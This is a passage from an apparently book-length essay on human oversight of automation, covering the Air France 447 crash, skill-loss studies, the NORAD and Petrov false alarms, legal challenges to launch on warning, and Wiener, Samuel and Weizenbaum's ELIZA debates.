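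By 02:10:36 the left-hand speed display was working again, after being wrong for 29 seconds. For a moment the situation was recoverable without much difficulty, because the aircraft was still flying and the pilot had lowered the nose to about 6 degrees.

The stall warning started again at 02:10:51, this time for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The flying pilot applied full thrust and pulled the nose up. That is close to what he would have done near the ground, but in the thin air at 37,000 feet the engines had little power to spare. The aircraft rose to about 38,000 feet, slowed and began to fall.

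At 02:11:37 the pilot on the left took control, and his colleague took it back almost at once without saying so. Five seconds later the captain entered the cockpit. Within a few more seconds the stall warning stopped, because the measured speeds were so low that the computers rejected them as invalid. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up, and its wings were meeting the air at more than 40 degrees.

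Soon after 02:12 the flying pilot finally pushed the nose down. The readings became valid again and the stall warning came back, which must have been bewildering, because he had done the right thing. At 02:13:32 he said that they were about to reach 10,000 feet, and a little later both men were moving their sidesticks at the same time. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

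### How far the crash supports Bainbridge

Much of this matches Bainbridge's account. The computers had flown smoothly through the cruise, then gave up control at night, in cloud, near the upper limit of the aircraft's safe speeds and heights. The pilots had seconds to work out what was happening. They also lacked practical training in flying by hand at high altitude. Each had practised for unreliable speed readings in a simulator, the pilot on the right only four months earlier, but without the many fault messages they now faced. Regulators and manufacturers assumed that pilots would remember how to recognise an approaching stall, although most would rarely meet one after basic training.

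The flying pilot, though, had never had much chance to acquire the particular skill he needed, so "lost skill" does not quite describe his case. He had held a glider licence since 2001 and had flown 191 hours in the previous three months. BEA could explain his first pull on the stick by surprise, but it offered several possible reasons why he kept pulling and could not choose between them. One was that he may have thought they were flying too fast.

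The equipment made a correct diagnosis harder. The computers had changed mode because of a check designed to catch icing in several probes at once, but the crew received no message that their speed readings were unreliable. A separate alert about their altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the long stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot where to steer, disappeared and then came back with a command to climb. The flying pilot may have followed it despite the stall warning, which would be an instance of automation bias. The two sidesticks were not linked, so neither pilot could easily see what the other was doing.

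The crew was also poorly organised. The captain had chosen the less experienced co-pilot as his deputy, but had only implied this. In the emergency, the more experienced co-pilot took the lead without formally taking command.

Airbus and Air France had known that the probes were deficient. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that they began to modify the fleet on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The European regulator had examined earlier cases of icing and decided not to require the change.

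The crews in those earlier cases also lost their speed readings in cruise, and they survived, although they had spent their working lives with the same automation. BEA found that almost all who heard a stall warning had considered it irrelevant, and that none had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed. So the mistakes in the first few seconds were common, but the pilot of flight 447 differed in that he kept pulling back on the stick. The crash shows that Bainbridge's problem can kill people, but one accident with this many causes cannot show how much skill pilots in general have lost.

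### Measuring lost skill

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested that question more directly in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded the flying, and asked at intervals what the pilots were thinking about.

The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step, or recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

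This result supports Bainbridge's argument about knowledge better than her argument about manual control. It also suggests that airlines that want to preserve their pilots' skills should do more than tell them to fly by hand occasionally, because a pilot can hold a heading perfectly without knowing where the aircraft is. But the study had only 16 participants and did not follow them over time, so the pilots who daydreamed may have been weaker navigators from the start. The researchers also could not compare these pilots with similar ones who had never used automation.

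A study of doctors comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Newer equipment uses AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 specialists at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each specialist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They then used AI for some examinations but not others, so the researchers could see whether their unaided work had changed.

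In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, working without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The difference is 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The difference remained after adjusting for factors including patients' age and sex.

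If AI caused the fall, it did so remarkably quickly, in experienced people who still did nearly half their examinations without it. They may have searched less carefully because they had got used to a machine pointing things out. That would be a change of habit rather than a loss of knowledge, and perhaps easier to reverse.

There are other possible explanations, however. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first, and busier doctors may miss more. When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved before they had it. AI raises the detection rate in most trials, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed. The study doesn't settle the matter, but it gives good reason to worry about lost skill and to run a trial in which some doctors never get the AI.

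### The moral crumple zone

An operator who has lost practice, or never had it, may still have to answer for what happens. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this position after the part of a car that collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. She argues that a person in an automated system can end up protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. When the system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, despite having had only limited control over it.

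Flight 447 is one of her main examples, along with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In both cases, she argues, people remembered the operators' errors more readily than the design decisions that had made those errors likely. The errors are easier to remember because an investigator can describe a pilot pulling back on a stick in one sentence, but needs several pages to explain why a stall warning stops when a stall gets worse.

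The pilots of flight 447 are not an ideal example, though, because they had more than nominal control. The aircraft responded to the sidestick, and for most of the first minute a modest push forward would have saved it. The official investigators also discussed training, displays, probes and regulators at length, and Air France and Airbus later stood trial for manslaughter. A person can share the blame for an accident without being a scapegoat. Elish's idea is most useful as a prompt to compare how much control someone had with how much blame they received.

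That comparison is a problem for the argument from responsibility. In Rahwan's version, someone who will suffer for a mistake has a reason to prevent it. The pilots of flight 447, who died with their passengers, had as strong a reason as anyone could have, but that did not help them understand their instruments. Accountability can make people try harder, but it can't supply missing practice or information. An employer that keeps an operator mainly so that somebody can answer for the outcome may gain very little safety.

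A car accident fits the concept better. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and brake if necessary, but she had been looking at a phone. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. It had also reduced the crew in its test cars from two people to one, so Vasquez had to do alone the kind of watching that Mackworth's subjects could not keep up for much more than half an hour.

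Vasquez was still at fault, since a person whose whole job is to watch should not be streaming a television show. But Uber had designed the job and decided how much the car should rely on her. Prosecutors concluded in 2019 that they had no basis for a criminal case against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

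## Nuclear warning and the decision to launch

The officers who watch for a nuclear attack have little to do until their instruments suddenly show one. They have never faced a real attack, but they have dealt with many false alarms, which people who want a human in the loop often cite as their best evidence.

### From the sensor to the launch key

In 1980, American warning satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch, and radars on the ground then tracked the missile. Because the two kinds of sensor respond to different things, a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one will probably not cause one in the other. The data went to computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and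 to the Pentagon's command centre. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to all of these posts.

When a signal looked suspicious, the officers on duty conferred. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators, describe three stages:

- In a missile display conference, duty officers evaluated the signal, and NORAD's commander judged whether it could be a threat to North America.
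- A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order first steps to protect the forces.
- A missile attack conference would bring in the president. Nobody had ever called one.

If the president ordered a launch, a coded message would go to the launch crews. In an underground control centre for land-based missiles, two officers would check the code and turn their keys together. The president and the crews are both in the loop, because the missiles do not launch until both have acted.

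Most alarms ended at the first stage. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, nearly seven a day, usually because a sensor had detected a harmless heat source or someone had adjusted the sensor. They held another 147 to evaluate possible threats, about one every four days. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference.

A missile from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, puts the warning time from satellites at 25 to 30 minutes. A 1960s system had given three to seven minutes of warning for missiles launched from submarines off the American coast.

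The president's time to decide is the missile's flight time minus the time needed to assess the warning, reach the president, and carry out the launch order. If these steps take 8, 5, and 10 minutes, the president has 7 minutes to decide when the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and none when a submarine fires it from 12 minutes away. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have between three and seven minutes.

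"Launch on warning" means firing nuclear missiles because sensors show an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Supporters argue that missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, so a president who waits for proof may lose them. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a critic of the system, thought that the United States weakened an important safeguard in the late 1970s, when it added such an option to its war plans. Until then, he argued, leaders had expected to confirm that an attack was in progress before responding.

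### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's displays showed a huge Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. The attack was a simulation that engineers had been testing on NORAD's computers, and it had somehow got into the live warning system. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its request failed for lack of funds.

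Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to Carter in a memo (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown 1979, in *NORAD False Alarm*). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed something was wrong, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. Within six minutes they had concluded that the attack was false. (The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to reach its own assessment.) Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off. The aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war had also taken off without him.

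Brown was reassured that the design "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". He also told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, whereas Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had a reason to play down the incident, but he was writing within two weeks of it to a president who could check his account, so his version is probably more reliable.

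A 46-cent chip caused the next serious alarm. To test its lines to the other command posts, NORAD constantly sent them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. At about 2:26 a.m. SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later, more. SAC telephoned NORAD, but the officers there saw nothing unusual because they had no display of what their equipment was sending. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The missiles vanished from SAC's screens, then land-based ones appeared, and later the Pentagon began to see missiles too.

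All the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater report that they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everybody knew the data were wrong. But following the checklist for such a conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

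NORAD then ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the false missile warnings recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, described one of these alarms in his memoirs. Brzezinski's military assistant telephoned him at three in the morning, waking him to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then rang again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States would have to hit back. He was about to call the president when the assistant rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, but Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November.

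Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war. They thought it prudent to start the bombers' engines, since bombers on the ground are vulnerable and crews could switch the engines off again. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. Both judgements may be right, because Soviet officers could have seen American forces preparing without knowing why. When reporters asked whether the American and Soviet warning systems might set each other off in a chain reaction, a Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

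### Petrov's night, told twice

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) tells the familiar version. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a software engineer, was the duty officer at a secret centre near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. Three weeks earlier the Soviet Air Force had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad. Satellite data indicated that a missile had taken off from a base in Montana, then that four more had followed.

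Petrov had about ten minutes to judge whether this was an attack. He had often heard in briefings that the Americans would begin with a massive strike, so an attack with five missiles made little sense. The ground radars showed nothing. He also had reason to distrust the satellite system, which had gone into service the year before although it was not fully ready. He correctly reported a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds as rocket flames. In this version, Petrov saved the world, because a Soviet counter-strike would have been the natural response if he had reported an attack.

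Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear arsenal and runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, accepts Petrov's account of the night but argues that Soviet leaders were not ready to launch on warning, and that geography would have made it impossible anyway. He therefore rejects the ending that others have given the story, which assumes they were ready. The Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. In the 1980s it was moving towards a quicker option, firing some missiles after the first warheads had landed and before the rest arrived. Under either plan, he writes, it would not have launched any missiles until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

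Podvig also corrects the usual picture of Petrov's position. Once the computer classified a signal as a launch, it automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command. The command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would each have assessed it, and Podvig is certain that somebody there would have recognised it as false. If nobody had, the General Staff and the political leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which put the forces into a state from which they could retaliate.

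On this account, Petrov was an adviser and not part of the loop. His superiors received the computer's alarm along with his opinion, so he could not have held it back by staying silent, and confirming it would not have fired a missile.

Podvig knows Soviet procedures far better than most people who retell the story, and his correction is convincing about what those procedures allowed. What frightened leaders would have done is less certain, and he admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Even a preliminary command would have been dangerous if American intelligence had noticed it. Podvig still thinks Petrov deserves praise. The satellites' designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the data, so it took courage to ring a superior and insist that the computer was wrong. Petrov himself thought foreigners exaggerated his heroism.

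### What the false alarms show about human judgement

The argument from competence still holds after Podvig's correction, because it never depended on Petrov having saved the world. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, people recognised that the attack warnings their computers had passed on were false. They considered whether an attack made sense, which none of the machines could do, and checked the warnings against other sensors.

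But that second method does not need a person, because a computer can compare NORAD's messages with the satellites' data. After June 1980, NORAD added programs to check that its outgoing messages matched the input, changed the format of its test messages, and built a separate centre for testing software. According to the GAO, the repairs had cost more than $16 million by 1985. Before the June alarms, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he had to compare the two sources of data first. To their credit, the people in the system had been more cautious than their instructions, but better instructions and engineering could do part of their work.

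The first method depends heavily on the state of the world. Suppose the system shows a false mass attack about once every 200 days, roughly its record in 1979 and 1980, and never misses a real one. On a quiet day, the chance of a real attack might be one in a million. A warning that day has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being true, and an officer who disbelieves it is almost certainly right. In a grave crisis, the daily chance of an attack might be 1 in 100, and the same warning would be true about two times out of three. Missing radar signals would still count against the warning, but an officer might have to decide before the radars could have seen anything.

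The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that officers were sceptical of the November 1979 alarm from the start because tension was low. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same alarm could have been more dangerous during a confrontation or a Soviet missile test. Petrov's case is more impressive because he doubted the computer when an attack seemed less far-fetched.

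The record also contains only false alarms. Officers have shown that they can reject these, but nobody knows how often they would reject a real attack. Hart and Goldwater raised this problem when they noted an "air of confusion" after the command posts had dismissed the data on 3 June, and asked whether the officers could have dealt with a genuine attack that followed a burst of false data.

### Can a computer declare war?

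Clifford Johnson, a Londoner who managed computers at Stanford University, thought that launch on warning left no room for this judgement. The deployment of American cruise missiles in his home town prompted him to sue Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, which he did on 29 February 1984 with the support of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility.

Johnson's complaint appears in an online digest about computer risks, Moore and Horning (1985). The complaint defines a launch-on-warning capability as any set of procedures under which nuclear missiles that cannot be recalled may be launched in response to an electronic warning, before anyone has conclusively confirmed that hostilities have begun. Johnson argued that the time for a response is too short for competent judgement by the president or anyone acting for him, so the system is essentially autonomous and a computer error could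 start a war. He concluded that the procedures surrender Congress's power to declare war and the president's command of the armed forces, both of which the US Constitution gives to people. He asked the court only to declare the procedures unconstitutional in peacetime, not to order an end to them.

A district judge dismissed the case in July 1984. Johnson appealed, and three Ninth Circuit judges questioned both sides at a hearing a year later (transcript, *Johnson vs. Weinberger*, 1985). They asked Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, whether Congress could fix the problem by approving the policy. She answered that approval would resolve the objection about declaring war, but not the objection that a president who hands the decision to a computer can no longer exercise discretion.

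John Penrose, for the government, argued that the question did not belong in court, whether or not launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to black Americans. Under a 1962 precedent, *Baker v. Carr*, judges stay out of questions that the Constitution leaves to the other branches of government, and he said that military and diplomatic affairs were such questions. He also said that a president may commit forces for a limited time without a declaration of war, and that a nuclear launch would be limited in time. A judge replied, "It would be very limited in time for everyone." When Penrose argued that Congress had paid for whatever system existed, the same judge replied that paying for something does not amount to approving it.

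One of the judges then made Johnson's case better than his lawyer had. The judge reasoned that if a computer will decide whether to strike, no human decides at the moment of launch. The last human decision was to install the system, so installing it is in effect a declaration of war conditional on a future event. Penrose said he was not sure that this was Johnson's theory, but it is a good argument. With Watt's governor, too, people had made their choice beforehand.

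On appeal, the judges asked whether the capability existed. Brisson said that it did, then that the government had openly threatened it and that it was "certainly possible", and then that the complaint might need amending. She did not want to call military witnesses about their actual orders. In November 1985 the court upheld the dismissal. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported that the judges found no evidence that the government had officially adopted such a policy, and that federal courts may not give advisory opinions. The district judge had instead called the matter a political question. Neither court decided whether a president may delegate the decision to a machine.

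Johnson's literal claim was weak, since every American account of the system has people at each stage. Hart and Goldwater wrote that only trained personnel could direct any action in response to a warning. His argument about competent judgement was stronger. A president who has five minutes and knows only what the warning system has reported can say yes or no, but can't tell which is right. Bainbridge described much the same problem among chemical plant operators. Johnson's case was also hard to prove, because launch procedures are among a government's most closely guarded secrets.

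### Hering's question and Perimeter's crew

The crews who would launch the missiles have even less information. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training for a missile launch crew. He asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president.

The Air Force could teach Hering to check that a code was genuine. A genuine code proves that the order came through the proper channel, but not that the president had good reasons or was in his right mind. Hering had not refused any order, but the Air Force took him off the course, and in 1975 a board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know about the president's reasons or state of mind, and Hering answered that he did, because he was a human being.

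His question raises a difficulty for all four arguments for keeping a person involved. A launch officer underground has no satellite data, so he adds almost nothing to the system's competence. It would be unfair to hold him responsible for a judgement that the Air Force forbade him to make. The argument from dignity hardly seems to apply when millions of people die without anyone having considered them individually. The argument from refusal still applies, because a president who gives a mad order needs officers to carry it out. But officers can refuse a wicked order only if they can recognise one, and an officer who always demanded reasons might also block a justified order.

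Defense Secretary James Schlesinger seems to have shared Hering's worry. In the last weeks of Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974, he reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. He had the rank to add himself to the chain informally, though no law gave him a veto.

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill them before they could order a reply, so in the 1980s their engineers built Perimeter, a system that could retaliate without them but still relied on a human crew. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic. Once certain conditions held, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a loss of contact with the political and military leaders, a few officers deep in a bunker could launch special rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their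 silos.

The Soviet designers had also considered a fully automatic version, without the officers, but rejected it. The officers made Perimeter safer if they could notice that an earthquake or a broken cable had caused a false signal. It is less clear how they would have checked, since the system was meant for use when nobody could be reached by telephone. Blair worried that so much automation left the launch to so few people. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, argued instead that Perimeter could make a leader less likely to launch on a doubtful warning. The leader could wait to find out whether the missiles were real, he reasoned, because retaliation would follow even if the leader were killed.

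### The case against delay and refusal

Supporters of a quick launch reply that this caution weakens deterrence, which works only if an enemy believes that an attack will bring retaliation. An enemy who expects the president to hesitate, or the crews to refuse, may conclude that a surprise attack could succeed. Penrose asked the appeal judges to imagine a Soviet submarine off Washington whose missile could arrive in three minutes, "maybe 90 seconds next year". One of the judges agreed that the technology to respond would be a powerful deterrent. On this view, a human who can refuse to launch is a weakness that an enemy might exploit, and doubts like Hering's make war more likely if they become known.

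This is a serious argument, but it proves less than its supporters need. Suppose that an attacker hopes to gain *G* from a first strike, would lose *C* if the victim retaliated, and thinks that retaliation has a probability *q*. The attacker should expect to lose more than it gains whenever *qC* is greater than *G*. If it would lose a hundred times what it could gain, any probability of retaliation above 1 per cent is enough to make the attack a mistake. A real leader may not calculate like this, but the calculation suggests that deterrence can survive considerable doubt about whether a particular crew will turn its keys, whereas a single mistaken launch could be catastrophic.

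The need for speed also depends on the weapons. Missiles in silos create pressure to launch early, while submarines hidden at sea can retaliate days later. A country with enough submarines can let its president wait without inviting an attack. Bombers can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false. The argument about delay is therefore strongest for a country whose weapons are few and easy to find, or whose leaders could die before giving an order. Perimeter was supposed to solve that problem, and it did so without firing on warning alone.

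### What nuclear states have promised

Governments have recently begun to commit explicitly to human control over nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year, but Russia did not.

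On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was China's first such statement with the United States. In December Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Late in 2025 a large majority of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, but the United States and Russia voted against it. None of these commitments gives one state a right to inspect another's command system, and the Lima statement does not cover conventional weapons that choose their own targets.

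The Lima statement covers the decision to use the weapons, so a president who approved a launch after three minutes with a computer's summary would satisfy it. Perimeter's officers might satisfy it too. The statement clearly excludes only a fully automatic launch, which neither government was known to want. The American promise of 2022 goes further because it also covers the actions that inform the decision. People caught the error of 3 June 1980 at that stage, when SAC's officers telephoned NORAD and asked whether anybody there could see the missiles.

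## ELIZA and the decisions Weizenbaum would not give to computers

Almost twenty years before the false alarms at NORAD, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that somebody might let a computer decide when to start a nuclear war. Wiener taught at MIT and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He argued that a machine might act too fast for people to correct it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, later argued that some decisions should stay with people even if a computer could make them well.

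### Wiener's letter to the car workers

Jobs were one of Wiener's early worries. Wiener (1949), in *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, told the head of the American car workers' union that a leading company had asked him whether it should make automatic control equipment. On technical grounds, he would advise the company to build a small, cheap, fast computer, connect it to instruments such as photoelectric cells and thermometers, and let it move the machinery. Sensors would report each movement back to the computer, closing the control loop without a worker.

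He expected this to lead to factories without employees, and guessed that a crisis would come within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war took workers away. He refused to help the company but knew that others would soon have the same idea. So he offered to support Reuther whether the union chose to help produce the machines and keep the profits for labour, or to try to suppress the machines.

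Wiener thought that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept the conditions of slaves, even if the slaves are machines, and that machines were about to replace people "on the level not of energy, but of judgment". He did not claim that car workers did the job better than a computer would. He proposed that the union should own some of the machines, which is closer to Marx than to the mule spinners, who had defended a job.

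Little came of the letter. Wiener complained, in a passage reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, that union officials were "totally unprepared" for questions about the existence of labour. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* reports that more than a million American factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, lost their jobs in a first wave of automation that began in the 1960s. But automation raised overall unemployment far less than Wiener had feared. He also underestimated how hard it would be to connect a computer to a factory, where even menial jobs depend on eyesight.

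### A machine too fast to correct

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine's makers cannot always step in and change what it does, because people may work out why a machine did something only long after it has finished. Many of the people who give machines their instructions had assumed that makers could always intervene, since a machine can do only what its makers put into it.

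His best example was a program that played checkers (draughts), written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. It used numerical weights to judge a position and adjusted them according to which ones had gone with winning games. Samuel had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without saying how much each mattered. After eight or ten hours of play, it could beat Samuel.

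Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has working muscles but falls over because he cannot sense the position of his body. Similarly, an emergency stop is useless to somebody who does not know when to press it. In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed to maximise production goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped it. If the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 70,000, it has 5.4 million unsold bottles after 180 days, although the owner could have switched it off on any of those days. In general, if damage builds up at a rate *r* and people need a time *t* to notice, understand and act, the machine does *rt* of damage before they stop it.

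A learning machine that controlled nuclear weapons would be worse. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because nobody would be left to use the lessons, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules and destroy the country. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere once a machine has started must give it the purpose they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

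This is a problem for anyone who relies on a person on the loop. If the machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they have to make their judgements before it starts, as they did with the weights on Watt's governor. But choosing a steady speed for an engine is much easier than writing down everything a country wants from a war.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, only what people put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules he specified. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

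Samuel also had an answer to the example of his own program. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports his view that it beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, doing in seconds an analysis that would take a man years. He thought machines might one day rewrite their own rules or design better machines, but only after people had shown them how. Since showing them would require people to understand more, he expected people to stay ahead.

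IBM sold computers, so it had reason to want the public calm about them. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new* reproduces a 1960 newspaper report in which IBM experts offered this reassurance. But Samuel seems to have been sincere. In comments drafted at Stanford two decades later, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and objected to blaming the computer "for man's failings".

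Much of Samuel's refutation misses Wiener's argument, because the bottle factory has no will either and ruins its owner by following his instructions. In a 1949 essay quoted by Freethink, Wiener had already predicted that machines would do what people asked for and not what they ought to have asked for, which Samuel could have accepted.

Samuel and Wiener's real disagreement was about whether people who write a machine's instructions understand what it will do. Samuel's own checkers program is evidence against him. He specified how it would learn, but he did not know which weights it would end up with, and he could not have followed its calculations during a game. Someone could have checked them given several years, but that makes little practical difference. Samuel had a stronger case against Wiener's more dramatic claim that intelligent machines might come to dominate people, as a clever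 Greek slave might dominate a dull Roman master. Wiener supported that claim with an analogy, and a program that adjusts its weights at checkers is poor evidence for it.

Wiener also thought that people might give up control through carelessness. He said in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, published in U.S. News & World Report, that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness". Burck mentioned a fear that computers' neat decisions would tempt people to hand over important choices, including moral ones. Weizenbaum came to share this fear after he wrote a very simple program.

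### How ELIZA worked

Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English without understanding them. The program looked for ranked keywords in each sentence and normally used the highest-ranking one it found. A decomposition rule for that keyword split the sentence into parts, and a reassembly rule put some of the parts into a reply. The rules were in a separate script, so the same program could play different roles. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist.

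*Eliza, Part 1* (2011) reproduces the start of a conversation with a young woman that Weizenbaum published. The rules in his script account for every reply:

| What she typed | What the program did | What it printed |
|---|---|---|
| Men are all alike. | Found "alike" and took a stock question about similarity | In what way |
| They're always bugging us about something or other. | Found "always" and took a stock request for a case | Can you think of a specific example |
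| Well, my boyfriend made me come here. | Changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", then dropped the words before "your" | Your boyfriend made you come here |
| He says I'm depressed much of the time. | Changed "I'm" to "you are", found "depressed" on a short list of unhappy words, and put it into a ready-made sentence | I am sorry to hear you are depressed |
| It's true. I am unhappy. | Matched the same pattern, and used the next sentence on its list | Do you think coming here will help you not to be unhappy |

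The program also stored some remarks that contained "my". Later in the conversation the woman typed only "Bullies", which was not a keyword. The program retrieved her earlier remark and asked whether this had anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend had made her come there. It would have asked the same question after any other word that was not a keyword, though the question looks like a shrewd response to "Bullies".

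Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, so the apparent intelligence comes from the patient. Weizenbaum hoped that explaining the program's rules would destroy the illusion. Readers can now check those rules against the code, which Shrager (2021) published in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* after a search of MIT's archives.

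### The secretary and the psychiatrists

Weizenbaum's explanation did not have the effect he hoped for. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and must have known what it was. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording all the conversations so he could examine them, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. He concluded that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

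That conclusion is stronger than his evidence. A person may want privacy while writing a diary without believing that the diary understands, and few people want an employer to read their confessions. The stories do show that people would readily confide in a program, even when they had every opportunity to know how it worked.

The response of some psychiatrists alarmed Weizenbaum more. In 1966 Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, and two colleagues described a similar program and suggested that, if it proved beneficial, it could help hospitals that were short of therapists. One computer might handle several hundred patients an hour. They planned to keep the therapist, who would help design and run the system and so reach many more people, but would no longer take part in each conversation. The astronomer Carl Sagan later imagined rows of booths, like telephone booths, where people could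 talk to a computer therapist for a few dollars a session.

Weizenbaum was appalled that psychiatrists could see his program as the beginnings of a therapist. He asked what a doctor who regards himself as processing information and following rules must think he is doing when he treats a patient. Colby, however, was responding to a practical problem. Many patients in crowded hospitals hardly saw a therapist at all, and he had proposed testing the method before using it.

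### "Cannot" and "ought not"

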